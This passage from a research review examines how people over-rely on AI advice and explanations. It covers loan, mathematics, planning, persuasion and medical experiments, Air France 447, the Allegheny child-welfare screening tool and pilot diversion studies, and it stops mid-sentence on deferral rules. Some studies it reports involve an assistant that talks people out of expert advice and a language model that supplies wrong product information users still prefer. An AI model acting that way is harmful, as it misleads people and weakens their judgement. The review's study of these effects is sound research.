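### The illusion of understanding

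According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's hypothesis tests don't support this. He and colleagues found no significant differences in self-reported understanding between the dashboard and the scripted conversations, and concluded that their hypothesis about understanding was not supported. On trust, explanations made the system seem more understandable and predictable than a bare prediction did, but the conversation and the dashboard again did not differ significantly.

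The study also included a more objective measure, which compared the three factors each participant named as most important with a ranking of the factors that mattered most to the model. The agent group did significantly worse on this measure than the three other groups that received explanations. However, participants were naming the factors behind their own decisions, so someone who understood the model perfectly and disagreed with it would get a low score.

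He and colleagues suggest that the overreliance comes from the illusion of explanatory depth, Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 term for people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A participant who has asked four questions about a prediction and received four fluent answers may feel that she has examined it, even if nothing she learned bears on whether it is right. In the exploratory analysis, people who reported better understanding and more trust also tended to overrely more. That fits the illusion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that trusting people give high ratings and follow advice. A direct test would be to ask people how well they understood the model and then have them predict its output on new cases.

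Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had already found a similar difference between how useful an explanation feels and how much it helps. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using two datasets, or guessed people's professions from short biographies. Earlier studies had mostly used static explanations such as highlighted factors, but Liu and colleagues let people change the input and see how the prediction changed. In the reoffending tasks, participants with this tool were more likely to call the AI's help useful, but the tool did not improve performance in any of the tasks.

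A follow-up analysis of the reoffending tasks suggests why. People with the interactive version were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the factors that mattered most in the model's calculation. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction might reinforce people's existing biases. This is plausible because users of a what-if tool see only the effects of the changes they think to try, and someone who suspects that age matters will test age.

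Some people also find such tools hard to use. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to try explanations of a program that identifies birds. One version let them edit six features of the bird, such as wing colour, with two options each. This made 64 pictures possible, and half the participants found the editing overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and reset it before trying the next. The editor did help six participants work out what a confusing static chart meant. The study relied on ratings and interviews, and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

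*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose cars using either a conventional search engine or one based on a language model. The language model sometimes supplied incorrect product information. Participants reported a more satisfying experience with it even when their decisions were less accurate. A lender who judges an explanation tool by customer satisfaction could easily favor one that leads to less accurate decisions.

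### How explanation and AI advice perform in general

Overall, experiments on AI advice give little reason to expect much from explanations. The best-known meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), covers 106 experiments. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), it found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The same paper cites another meta-analysis, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that showing explanations with the AI's predictions helped no more than showing the predictions alone.

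Comparing the partnership with the better of its two members is a strict test. If an officer alone decides 60 files in 100 correctly, the model alone 75 and the two together 70, the officer has improved a lot, but the partnership still fails because the model does better alone. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as usual in difficult prediction tasks. They mention an exception, an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people and AI together beat the AI alone at judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions. People and the AI had similar accuracy on those tasks, which gives each more chances to correct the other.

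Open-ended conversation can go wrong even with a strong model. In a study by Bean and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong and what to do in ten medical scenarios. They identified relevant conditions less often than the models did when tested alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. The models evidently had useful knowledge that did not make it into the participants' answers. Participants could ask anything they liked, which suggests that limits on what people can ask are a small part of the problem.

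### Checking worked mathematics

Students did much better in an experiment that asked them to look for mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed each of 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read the reasoning as plain text. The other groups saw it as highlighted text in separate steps, as lines of simplified computer code, or as a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

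| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students scored significantly higher on both measures with each of the three new formats than with plain text. However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The new formats could therefore have raised verdict scores by making students more suspicious, without helping them tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to determine whether this happened.

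The results for finding the wrong step are more convincing. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a student who suspected a mistake and picked a step at random would be right at most a quarter of the time. The gain of 13 to 19 percentage points on this measure is good evidence that the formats helped people find errors.

Zhou and colleagues also claim faster responses, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average times ranged from 57.9 seconds with the diagram to 64.7 with plain text, and no difference between any two formats was significant. They report the same test statistic for verdicts, error location and time. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least some of these figures are probably copying errors. The results of the comparisons between pairs of formats differ from each other and are safer to rely on.

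The cause of the improvement is less clear. The new formats placed the problem and a short summary beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour throughout, and added buttons for moving through the steps. No group had only the buttons or only the colours and layout, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Students could move back and forth but could not ask a question, change a number or dispute a step, so the formats were closer to a well-designed static explanation with page-turning. The result is at least as much evidence for better layout as for interaction.

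### Whether people can check the answer

The loan and mathematics experiments suggest opposite conclusions, and one likely reason is that mathematical reasoning contains the evidence needed to check it. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The sides are 5 and 10 feet long, so the area is 50 square feet. If a solution doesn't convert inches to feet, a reader can catch the mistake without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

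An explanation of a credit prediction, by contrast, lets a participant check how the model reached its answer but not whether the answer is right. She might learn that the model gave most weight to credit history and that a higher income would have changed the result. Both statements may be true of the model, but they do not show whether this applicant is creditworthy, and the model can give the same kind of explanation for a wrong prediction as for a right one.

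This suggests that interaction may help when it lets people check the answer and harm when it only makes the answer more convincing. Fok and Weld (2024), whose argument Zhou and colleagues take up, had already claimed that explanations are useful only when they enable people to verify a prediction. Experiments with language models provide some support. Blanchard and colleagues report from work by Kim and colleagues that links to sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. Explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions, so a designer who gives a full explanation before inviting questions may discourage people from asking them.

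Mishra and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing more of how a system arrived at its advice. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

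People who saw the two assessments agree followed the advice more often, although agreement carried no information about whether it was right. Seeing the assessments conflict did not change people's decisions. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign outside the laboratory, and participants had no way to discover that it was uninformative here. Written explanations did improve accuracy, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this too to people following the advice more often, whether or not it was right. When advice is right three times in four, following it more often usually raises a person's score even if she is no better at spotting the errors.

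### When people could check and did not

An experiment on clarifying questions, which the system asks before it answers, raises a difficulty for the hypothesis. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to evaluate an assistant's plans for everyday tasks such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Each task had three fixed requirements, which stayed on the screen. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke one requirement. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant then followed those preferences.

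In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself, learn that she did, and recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive. She could find the error by comparing the plan with the list beside it.

People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct plans, 76% compared with 61%. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty plans was almost the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 percentage points, so the questions made people more willing to accept plans in general but hardly changed their ability to tell good ones from bad. People who had answered questions also spent less time reading each plan, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and felt less need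 to double-check, even though their trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

The effect was strongest in the parts of the task the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the faulty plans when the broken requirement concerned one of those parts, such as installation, and 43% when it concerned another part, which is close to the rate without any questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. But the plan also matched the person's stated preference in those parts, and that alone may have made people less careful. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The plans also had no real consequences, so people may have checked them less carefully than they would have with their own money at stake.

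The result shows that people may not check an answer even when checking is easy, because a pleasant exchange can persuade them that it is unnecessary. The result is still consistent with a narrower hypothesis, that interaction helps if it leads people to carry out a check that can expose the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom Zheng and colleagues cite, explain overreliance as a trade-off between the effort of checking and its expected benefit. A clarifying question leaves the effort the same but lowers the benefit people expect from checking.

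Vague doubt does not seem to substitute for checking either. After the experiment, participants were told about each planted error and asked whether they had noticed it. They had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they reported noticing the specific problem, 90% where they reported only suspecting that something was wrong, and 92% where they reported noticing nothing. People may misremember what they noticed, especially once they know the answer, but the difference between 24% and 90% is very large.

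The cleanest test would keep the conversation the same and vary only how easily people could check the answer, but none of these experiments did that. The loan and mathematics experiments also differed in their participants, instructions and kinds of explanation. The students, for instance, knew their job was to look for errors, whereas the loan participants were trying to make a good decision with some help.

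### Persuasion in conversation

A conversation can change people's minds even when the question has no checkable answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Their 407 participants read an expert assessment recommending that the city set money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

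In every version of the experiment, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The assistant always used the same prewritten arguments, but it was either warm, with praise and emojis, or neutral, and its examples were either tailored to the participant's job and hobbies or general. The neutral assistant with general examples had the largest effect on people's confidence in the experts. Warmth and tailoring each reduced that effect, and combining them restored some of it. These variations made no detectable difference to how many people changed their decision.

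The experiment was designed so that neither side was right, so it measures persuasion and cannot show overreliance. Switching may have been reasonable if the new arguments were good. The assistant also had the last word, and no group read its arguments as a plain document, so the conversation itself may have contributed little. The experiment does show that an assistant can turn people against expert advice on an unfamiliar subject without flattery or personal data. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to follow the assistant, though they did not trust it more.

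Studies disagree about whether tailoring political messages makes them more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents, and another with 77,000 participants in which personalisation made no useful difference. For a lender, the more immediate worry is that an assistant might talk an applicant out of a justified appeal without any tailoring, just by giving a calm, general and one-sided answer when she asks why she was refused.

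### Remedies and what they cost

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is not enough to protect their judgement. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants in all five groups decided first, but those with the agent still gave up most of their correct decisions when the AI disagreed. Deciding first may still help somewhat, but no group saw the advice straight away, so the results cannot show how much.

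Steering people back to their own reasons did not help significantly either. The fourth group in that experiment had a conversation about the factors they had named, and their RSR was 0.26, about the same as the 0.23 for the ordinary script. But this only partly tested Miller's proposal, because participants could still see the AI's recommendation. When Le and colleagues presented evidence without a recommendation, they found that people made better decisions.

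Designs that make people think harder, which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance. In the experiments Miller cites, people liked these designs least, and Mishra and colleagues note that they also demand more effort. An organisation that chooses software by how much its employees like it is therefore likely to reject the designs that best protect them from overreliance.

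Participants with the language-model agent also took longer, averaging 62 minutes, 40 more than those with only the prediction. Over ten applications, that is four extra minutes each, including any extra time spent on training and questionnaires, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A loan officer with one minute per file could not use such a tool, and a lender that gave her five would want evidence that the extra time improved her decisions.

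Warnings are easy to add, but general ones seem to achieve little. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as those who did not. A countermeasure in another study made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of the false claims they read. Similarly, the suspicious participants in the clarifying-questions experiment still accepted the faulty plans.

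More specific warnings seem to work better. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a loan officer who learns that a model often misjudges people who have recently changed jobs might take more care with those files. But someone first has to discover the pattern from records of past errors, and lenders often lack these records for applicants they refused. The warnings also don't help with failures that nobody has noticed yet.

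People can sometimes spot an AI's errors on unfamiliar cases on their own. Liu and colleagues included cases unlike those the AI had learned from, where its accuracy usually drops. In the reoffending tasks, participants were less likely to follow wrong predictions about unfamiliar cases than about familiar ones, and occasionally did slightly better than the AI. But in the profession task, people agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar cases, so a lender can't rely on its officers to be more careful when a case is unfamiliar.

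A second opinion from another AI system has a different drawback. When it disagrees with the first system, people rely less on that system whether or not it is right, according to research that Mishra and colleagues cite. RSR therefore goes up and RAIR goes down. This may be worthwhile where wrongly following the system does far more harm than wrongly overruling it, but it does not help the officer decide which system to believe.

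The remaining option is to direct people to what needs checking. Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant should ask users to compare a finished plan with their requirements, and that the system should run its own extra checks on the parts it has already asked about. They have not tested either idea. In the loan example, a tool could show the officer the disputed payment next to the applicant's bank statement and ask her to confirm which is correct before she decides. This would take longer than reading a score and be less pleasant than chatting about it, but it would give her evidence about the applicant that no explanation of the model contains.

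## How people make sense of a situation with an AI system

A loan officer who compares a disputed payment with a bank statement has moved from studying the score to working out whether the applicant missed the payment or someone recorded it wrongly. This work of building and revising an account of events is sensemaking.

Sensemaking differs from understanding a model, which means knowing how its inputs produce its output. The officer can recalculate the applicant's 5 points by hand and still not know whether the payment arrived. Sensemaking also differs from situation awareness, which is a person's state at a given moment of perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Sensemaking is the work of reaching that state and of repairing it when it turns out to be wrong. An ordinary loan file needs very little of this work, but a puzzling one may need a lot.

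Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sensible AI* that people will always need more than better explanations of models to make sense of a situation. They imagine a doctor who receives a predicted diagnosis, a chart of the symptoms that most influenced it and a tool for what-if questions. None of these shows her that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the model had little training data on patients like this one, or that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. Because the imagined software already answers what-if questions, the criticism applies to interactive explanations as well as static ones.

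### Frames and the facts that do not fit them

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues describe sensemaking as a process of fitting data and a frame to each other. A frame is a story, map, script or plan that connects separate facts. Their account has roughly five steps, which a loan file can illustrate:

1. The officer adopts a frame. High debt and a missed payment suggest a borrower in difficulty.
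2. She fits data to the frame. It tells her what to look for, so she checks the applicant's overdraft and pays no attention to a recent change of bank.
3. She notices something that does not fit. The applicant paid every other bill on time, including two in the same week as the missed payment.
4. She defends the frame or questions it. She might decide that the applicant ran short and chose which bills to pay, or she might ask for a bank statement.
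5. If the frame fails, she replaces it. The statement shows that the money left the old account and came back, so she now thinks the payment went astray when the applicant changed banks.

The change of bank was in the file from the start, but it became important only under the second frame. In Klein's account, people always start with a frame, and it influences what they treat as a fact worth noticing. Experts go through the same steps as novices but have more frames to choose from.

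Defending a frame is often sensible. An officer who abandoned her account whenever a fact did not fit would never finish a file, and sometimes the fact is wrong. The danger is that she explains away each misfit separately and never considers them together.

An AI system can affect any of these steps. A recommendation to refuse gives the officer a frame before she has read anything, a ranked list of factors determines which data she considers, and a screen that leaves out the applicant's dispute hides the fact that would have made her stop. Even if every item on the screen is accurate, the system can make it harder for her to discover that her account is wrong.

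### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The timings here come from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority. The captain left the cockpit at around 2:02, leaving two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure used to calculate airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections.

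The copilot who took over pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. The captain rejoined the copilots about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and the aircraft was still stalled when it hit the sea at 2:14:28. The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact.

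The autopilot was conventional automation, not trained on data, but the crew's difficulty could arise with any system that stops in the middle of a task. They had to work out why it had stopped while also doing its job. The BEA concluded that they never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and never diagnosed the stall; the cues they needed were poor.

| Cue | What reached the crew | Problem |
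|---|---|---|
| Reason for the disconnection | The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message clearly said so | Missing |
| Angle between wings and oncoming air | The cockpit had no display of it | Missing |
| Stall warning | It sounded briefly, then for 54 seconds without a break, then stopped and returned several times | Intermittent |
| Flight director bars, which show the pilot where to point the nose | They vanished and reappeared, at times calling for the nose to go up | Intermittent and misleading |
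| Shaking and noise | Both can occur in a stall, but they can also suggest excessive speed | Ambiguous |
| Altitude and rate of descent | The instruments showed a rapid fall | Available, but hard to reconcile with the rest |

One frame that fitted several of these cues was that the aircraft was flying too fast. During the descent, a copilot said he had the impression of a crazy speed. Raising the nose is a reasonable response to excessive speed, so this mistaken frame would have made it look correct, even though it is the worst response to a stall and proved fatal.

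The stall warning then gave the crew false feedback, stopping after the wrong action and returning after the right one. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The captain walked in only seconds before the long warning stopped, so he missed most of the clearest evidence of what was happening.

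The crew had no time to ask anything in the first minute, so an explanation they could question would have been useless. A short message prepared in advance might have helped. About 46 seconds passed between the disconnection and the start of the long stall warning. The computers already had the information for a line such as "airspeed readings disagree, hold pitch and thrust", which would have given the copilots the right frame and the first step of the procedure.

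Later, the crew needed to know whether the stall warning was silent because the aircraft was safe or because the computers could no longer detect a stall. A display reading "stall warning unavailable" would have distinguished these cases. The captain might have gained most from a summary of the previous 90 seconds, showing that the nose had been high since the disconnection, that the stall warning had sounded for nearly a minute and that the aircraft was now falling. The copilots could not give him this summary because they did not have that picture themselves.

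It is far from certain that any of this would have saved the aircraft. The copilots heard the words "stall, stall" for 54 seconds without acting on them, and that is about as direct as an explanation can be. People who are severely surprised may not take in another message. BEA's 41 recommendations covered pilot training, flight simulators and certification as well as cockpit design.

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft protection, which warns people about a danger, from hard protection, which stops them from taking the dangerous action. In normal operation, an A330's computers provide hard protection by preventing the pilots from pulling the nose up far enough to stall. Kong and colleagues caution that soft protection can fail when a person with poor situation awareness overrides it. On Flight 447, the same fault left the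 pilots with poor awareness and put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the hard protection and left only the warning.

### Child-welfare scores that a fault made wrong

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better with a faulty system. They answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means a social worker will investigate it. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 by the predicted risk that officials will later place a child outside the home or receive another report. If the score for placement risk reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

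Some of the scores on the screen were wrong because faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because the workers had no choice about those.

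The workers did pay attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county could investigate only a limited number, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

However, the workers did not follow the tool blindly. They screened in 66% of all cases shown as mandatory, but only 57% of those shown as mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. After investigation, officials opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. This suggests that the workers were identifying families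 who needed help, although nobody can know what an investigation would have found for the families they turned away.

The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Someone who ignored the tool and judged each report by the phone call and the family's records would also screen in more of the underestimated cases, since those families had more worrying histories. Decisions changed after August 2016, so not everyone ignored the scores, but workers may have given them some weight and other evidence more.

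De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this other evidence was a key reason for the result. The workers had heard the call and could open the administrative records themselves. The fault had damaged the figures going into the score but not the records, so a worker could read about a family's earlier contact with the service even when the model had received a zero. A second source is much less useful if it shares the fault of the first, as on Flight 447, where the same blocked probes affected both the autopilot and the speeds on the pilots' displays.

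The study cannot prove that independent access to the records caused the result, because every worker had that access. They also had time to look, years of practice deciding without a score, and permission to disagree with it. New employees who have always had the tool might be less ready to search the records. A trial could test the effect of access by giving some workers the score and a summary, and others the score and the full records, with errors planted in practice cases.

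The tool gave only a number, with no explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault to a worker who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family she remembered. In Klein's terms, that entry could have been the fact that did not fit. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. Trusting the list could have removed their reason to look for such a fact.

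The workers were also better at correcting scores that were too low than those that were too high. They made up for scores that were too low across the range, but for scores that were too high there was a clear difference only among the highest. This may be because a call or a record can reveal a danger the model missed, whereas evidence that a family is safe is harder to find. More than half of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory still led to an investigation.

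### Pilots choosing where to land

The call workers could form their own account because the information was available and they looked for it. A designer can also build a system to support that search. Zelun Tony Zhang, a computer scientist in Munich, spent several years studying this with airline pilots who have to divert, meaning they land somewhere other than their planned destination because of a technical fault, a sick passenger or a closed airport.

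Zhang's dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), reports interviews with four pilots. Their main worry about AI was that it would lack the judgement to depart from procedure in an unusual situation, not that they couldn't see inside it. Eight other pilots then tried two prototypes. They said they would not trust a system blindly, but they also did not want to check each recommendation for mistakes in the middle of an emergency. They explained that a diversion starts long before anything goes wrong, because they constantly update a plan B during normal flight.

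Zhang describes checking a recommendation as backward reasoning, from a proposed answer to the evidence for it. In forward reasoning, a pilot starts from the situation and works towards a choice. The difference matters for sensemaking because a pilot who reasons backward starts with a frame, or interpretation of the situation, that they did not form themselves.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared emergency recommendations with support during normal flight, using a flight simulator and 32 professional pilots. All the pilots had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, listing runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots had only this table. Another eight also received up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. A third group received no recommendations but could use the table during normal flight, with yellow and red highlights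 marking possible problems at each airport. The last group had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but every other flight to Hamburg would also have to divert, and Hanover was filling up. The system did not take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

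Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the plain table. Four did so with highlights alone, and three with highlights followed by recommendations. The researchers compared each AI version only with the plain table, and only the difference for recommendations alone was statistically significant. Applying their test to the six and the three gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain that difference. The experiment gives some evidence that recommendations narrowed the pilots' thinking, but it does not establish that supporting pilots while they reason avoids the problem. Pilots who asked also heard that Hanover was one of three airports their airline would prefer, which made it a more reasonable choice.

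The highlights introduced their own bias. They marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and pilots who knew the runways were perfectly usable still found the colour hard to ignore. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," one said. Highlighting can therefore influence how pilots see their options even when the system never recommends an airport.

The AI versions did save time in a scenario where an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. Pilots with the plain table took 85 to 119 seconds longer on average than the other groups. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). Many of them had already picked Casablanca as the place to divert to in an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without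 that preparation had to check the recommendation from the beginning.

Preparation helped less when Hamburg closed. The pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency in which they would need the nearest suitable runway, but now they had plenty of time and needed an airport convenient for Hamburg. They had to replace their frame, which the earlier support had not prepared them to do.

The interviews afterwards also showed which explanations the pilots wanted. Seventeen of the 32 asked what the figures covered, for example whether the flying time included the approach or the remaining fuel included the final reserve. Only a few asked why the system recommended an airport or how it weighted its criteria. Questions about the figures have short, factual answers that a designer could put on the screen, and a pilot needs those answers to fit the data into her own account of the situation.

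### Making sense with other people, and afterwards

Klein's account mostly describes one person making sense of one problem. The organisational theorist Karl Weick treats sensemaking as social and retrospective. In his account, people interpret events with colleagues in mind, and often discover what they think by looking back at what they have said and done. He lists seven properties of sensemaking, and Kaur and colleagues derive a claim about AI explanations from each.

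| Weick's property | Claim about explanations of AI |
|---|---|
| It involves a person's identity | People accept the explanation that shows them in a good light |
| It is social | The same explanation works differently in different teams and organisations |
| It is retrospective | An explanation that arrives before people have had time to reflect does harm |
| People's own actions shape what they see | The order in which people view explanations changes what they understand |
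| It is ongoing | Interruptions, and the emotions they cause, change what people take away |
| It relies on a few cues | Highlighting different parts leads to different understandings |
| It favours the plausible over the accurate | People who have a plausible explanation stop looking for the correct one |

Some of these claims agree with the experiments. The red runways at Berlin are a clear example of highlighting that changed people's judgement, and the heart-attack scenario shows that it helps to reflect before seeing a recommendation. The third claim needs qualifying, because participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues still overrelied on the AI when they decided first. Kaur and colleagues illustrate the seven properties with stories, and they acknowledge that the stories do not prove that a property caused the outcome.

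Their design suggestions are based on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. These organisations expect failure and distrust simple explanations of odd events. A diagnostic system designed along these lines would show cases with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis, along with the inputs that the model treated as unimportant. It would prompt people for a reason when they disregard the prediction, and have each member of the medical team review the case alone before they discuss it. A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study also tries to get independent opinions. As captain, he avoids naming his preferred airport first, because the first officer would probably agree and he would lose an independent check.

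In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) takes the social view furthest. She maps what research on human-centred AI has covered, using a scoping review of 101 papers, and combines this with an argument about crises such as disasters and climate change. She finds that the research concentrates on idealised situations and neglects time pressure, moral dilemmas and changing groups of people. Much of the older work on control likewise assumes one operator and one machine, while a disaster response can involve many agencies and several AI systems.

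Her main argument is that an optimising system needs a fixed objective, but in a crisis people's goals change as they learn what is happening. A relief agency might first try to deliver as much food as possible, then find that the roads are unsafe and decide that protecting its drivers comes first. A system that kept maximising deliveries would still be following the earlier priority. Comes therefore wants AI that leaves room for more than one interpretation and supports public deliberation about values. Her paper is a research agenda, and she has not tested whether systems built this way lead to better decisions.

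### Whether the idea is too vague to use

A sceptic could argue that sensemaking may be too broad a concept to help an engineer choose what to put on a screen, because it now covers a copilot's mistake about airspeed, a captain's tact and a society's debate about its values. Advice based on it can also conflict. Comes values ambiguity because it lets people reinterpret a problem, but the crew of Flight 447 had far too much of it and needed to settle on the correct interpretation within seconds. Weick's preference for plausibility over accuracy adds to the difficulty, because a crew that had confidently agreed the plane was flying too fast would have made sense of the situation in his terms and still crashed.

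The objection is much stronger against the broad versions of the idea than against Klein's data-frame account, which leads to specific design questions that an engineer can answer. Does the system display why it has stopped? Can a person tell whether silence means that all is well or that a reading is missing? Does that person have a source of information that does not share the system's faults? Does the screen show facts that count against the recommendation? Flight 447 and the Allegheny hotline are reasons to ask each of these questions.

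Researchers can also use Klein's account to measure how people make sense of a situation. They can give people a first impression, plant a fact that contradicts it, and record how long people take to mention the fact, whether they check it and whether they change their minds. The Hamburg scenario came close to this, since the researchers could note who brought up the traffic at Hanover without prompting. They also had the pilots think aloud and sorted the 96 decisions by the options each pilot considered and the reasoning they used. This method misses anything a pilot thinks but does not say. It also relied heavily on one person's judgement, because two researchers independently coded only four transcripts and agreed on a set of codes, and then one of them coded the rest alone.

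When each case has a right answer, measures of reliance already show whether people reached it, and studying sensemaking mainly shows how they got there. It is more useful when experts disagree. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues consulted four pilots, who said they would take the heart-attack patient to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, mostly because it was about ten minutes closer. With no agreed right answer, counting correct answers would have been pointless, but the researchers could still examine whether a pilot had compared the options or accepted the first one on the list.

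### People on the receiving end

People affected by a decision also have to make sense of the result, often with much less information than those who made it. Kaur and colleagues mention a patient who fears a particular disease because of her family history or something she read online. An explanation of the predicted diagnosis may list the symptoms that counted most without mentioning that disease, so it does not address the frame she already had.

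Andrew Rebera and colleagues argue that being unable to make sense of an unwelcome event, or to come to terms with it, is itself an injury, which they call hermeneutic harm. They think AI makes this harm more likely, even when the system has no flaw or bias and nobody has misused it. On this view, a refused applicant can suffer the harm even if the refusal was correct. If she has always paid her bills and considers herself careful with money, learning from a letter that she scored 5 when she needed 6 gives her the cause of the refusal but no explanation she can connect with what she knows about her own life.

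Helping an applicant come to terms with a refusal goes beyond the practical reasons for explaining a decision, such as helping her appeal or improve her next application. It is also harder to achieve or measure. Some people will not accept a refusal however well the lender explains it, and a soothing but false story might satisfy others. The explanation therefore still has to be true, and the applicant should be able to check it against her own records.

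When a person and an AI system decide together, it can be hard to establish what led to the decision. Suppose a fault raised an Allegheny family's risk score and the family was then investigated. The call worker might sincerely say that the phone call worried her, and the county's engineers could truthfully point to a faulty database query, but neither might know how much the score had influenced her. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research with affected communities in which people's sense of fair treatment depended partly on whether and how officials told families about their risk information, and on how much people already distrusted the child-welfare system. They also praise Allegheny County for disclosing the fault, which organisations seldom do. Without that disclosure, a family could have questioned the call worker at length and never learned that the score was wrong.

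## When a decision should pass between person and machine

The Allegheny call workers decided every report themselves and used the score as advice. Many organisations would rather let a system decide the easy cases and leave the rest to a person. This is called deferral, and it requires a rule for choosing which cases go to the person. The obvious rule, deferring whenever the system's confidence is low, may not help because a person may find the same cases even harder.

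### From refusing a case to deferring it

The standard rule for an unsure system comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition systems that could refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal always costs *c*. In modern notation, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out, the system should refuse case *x* when

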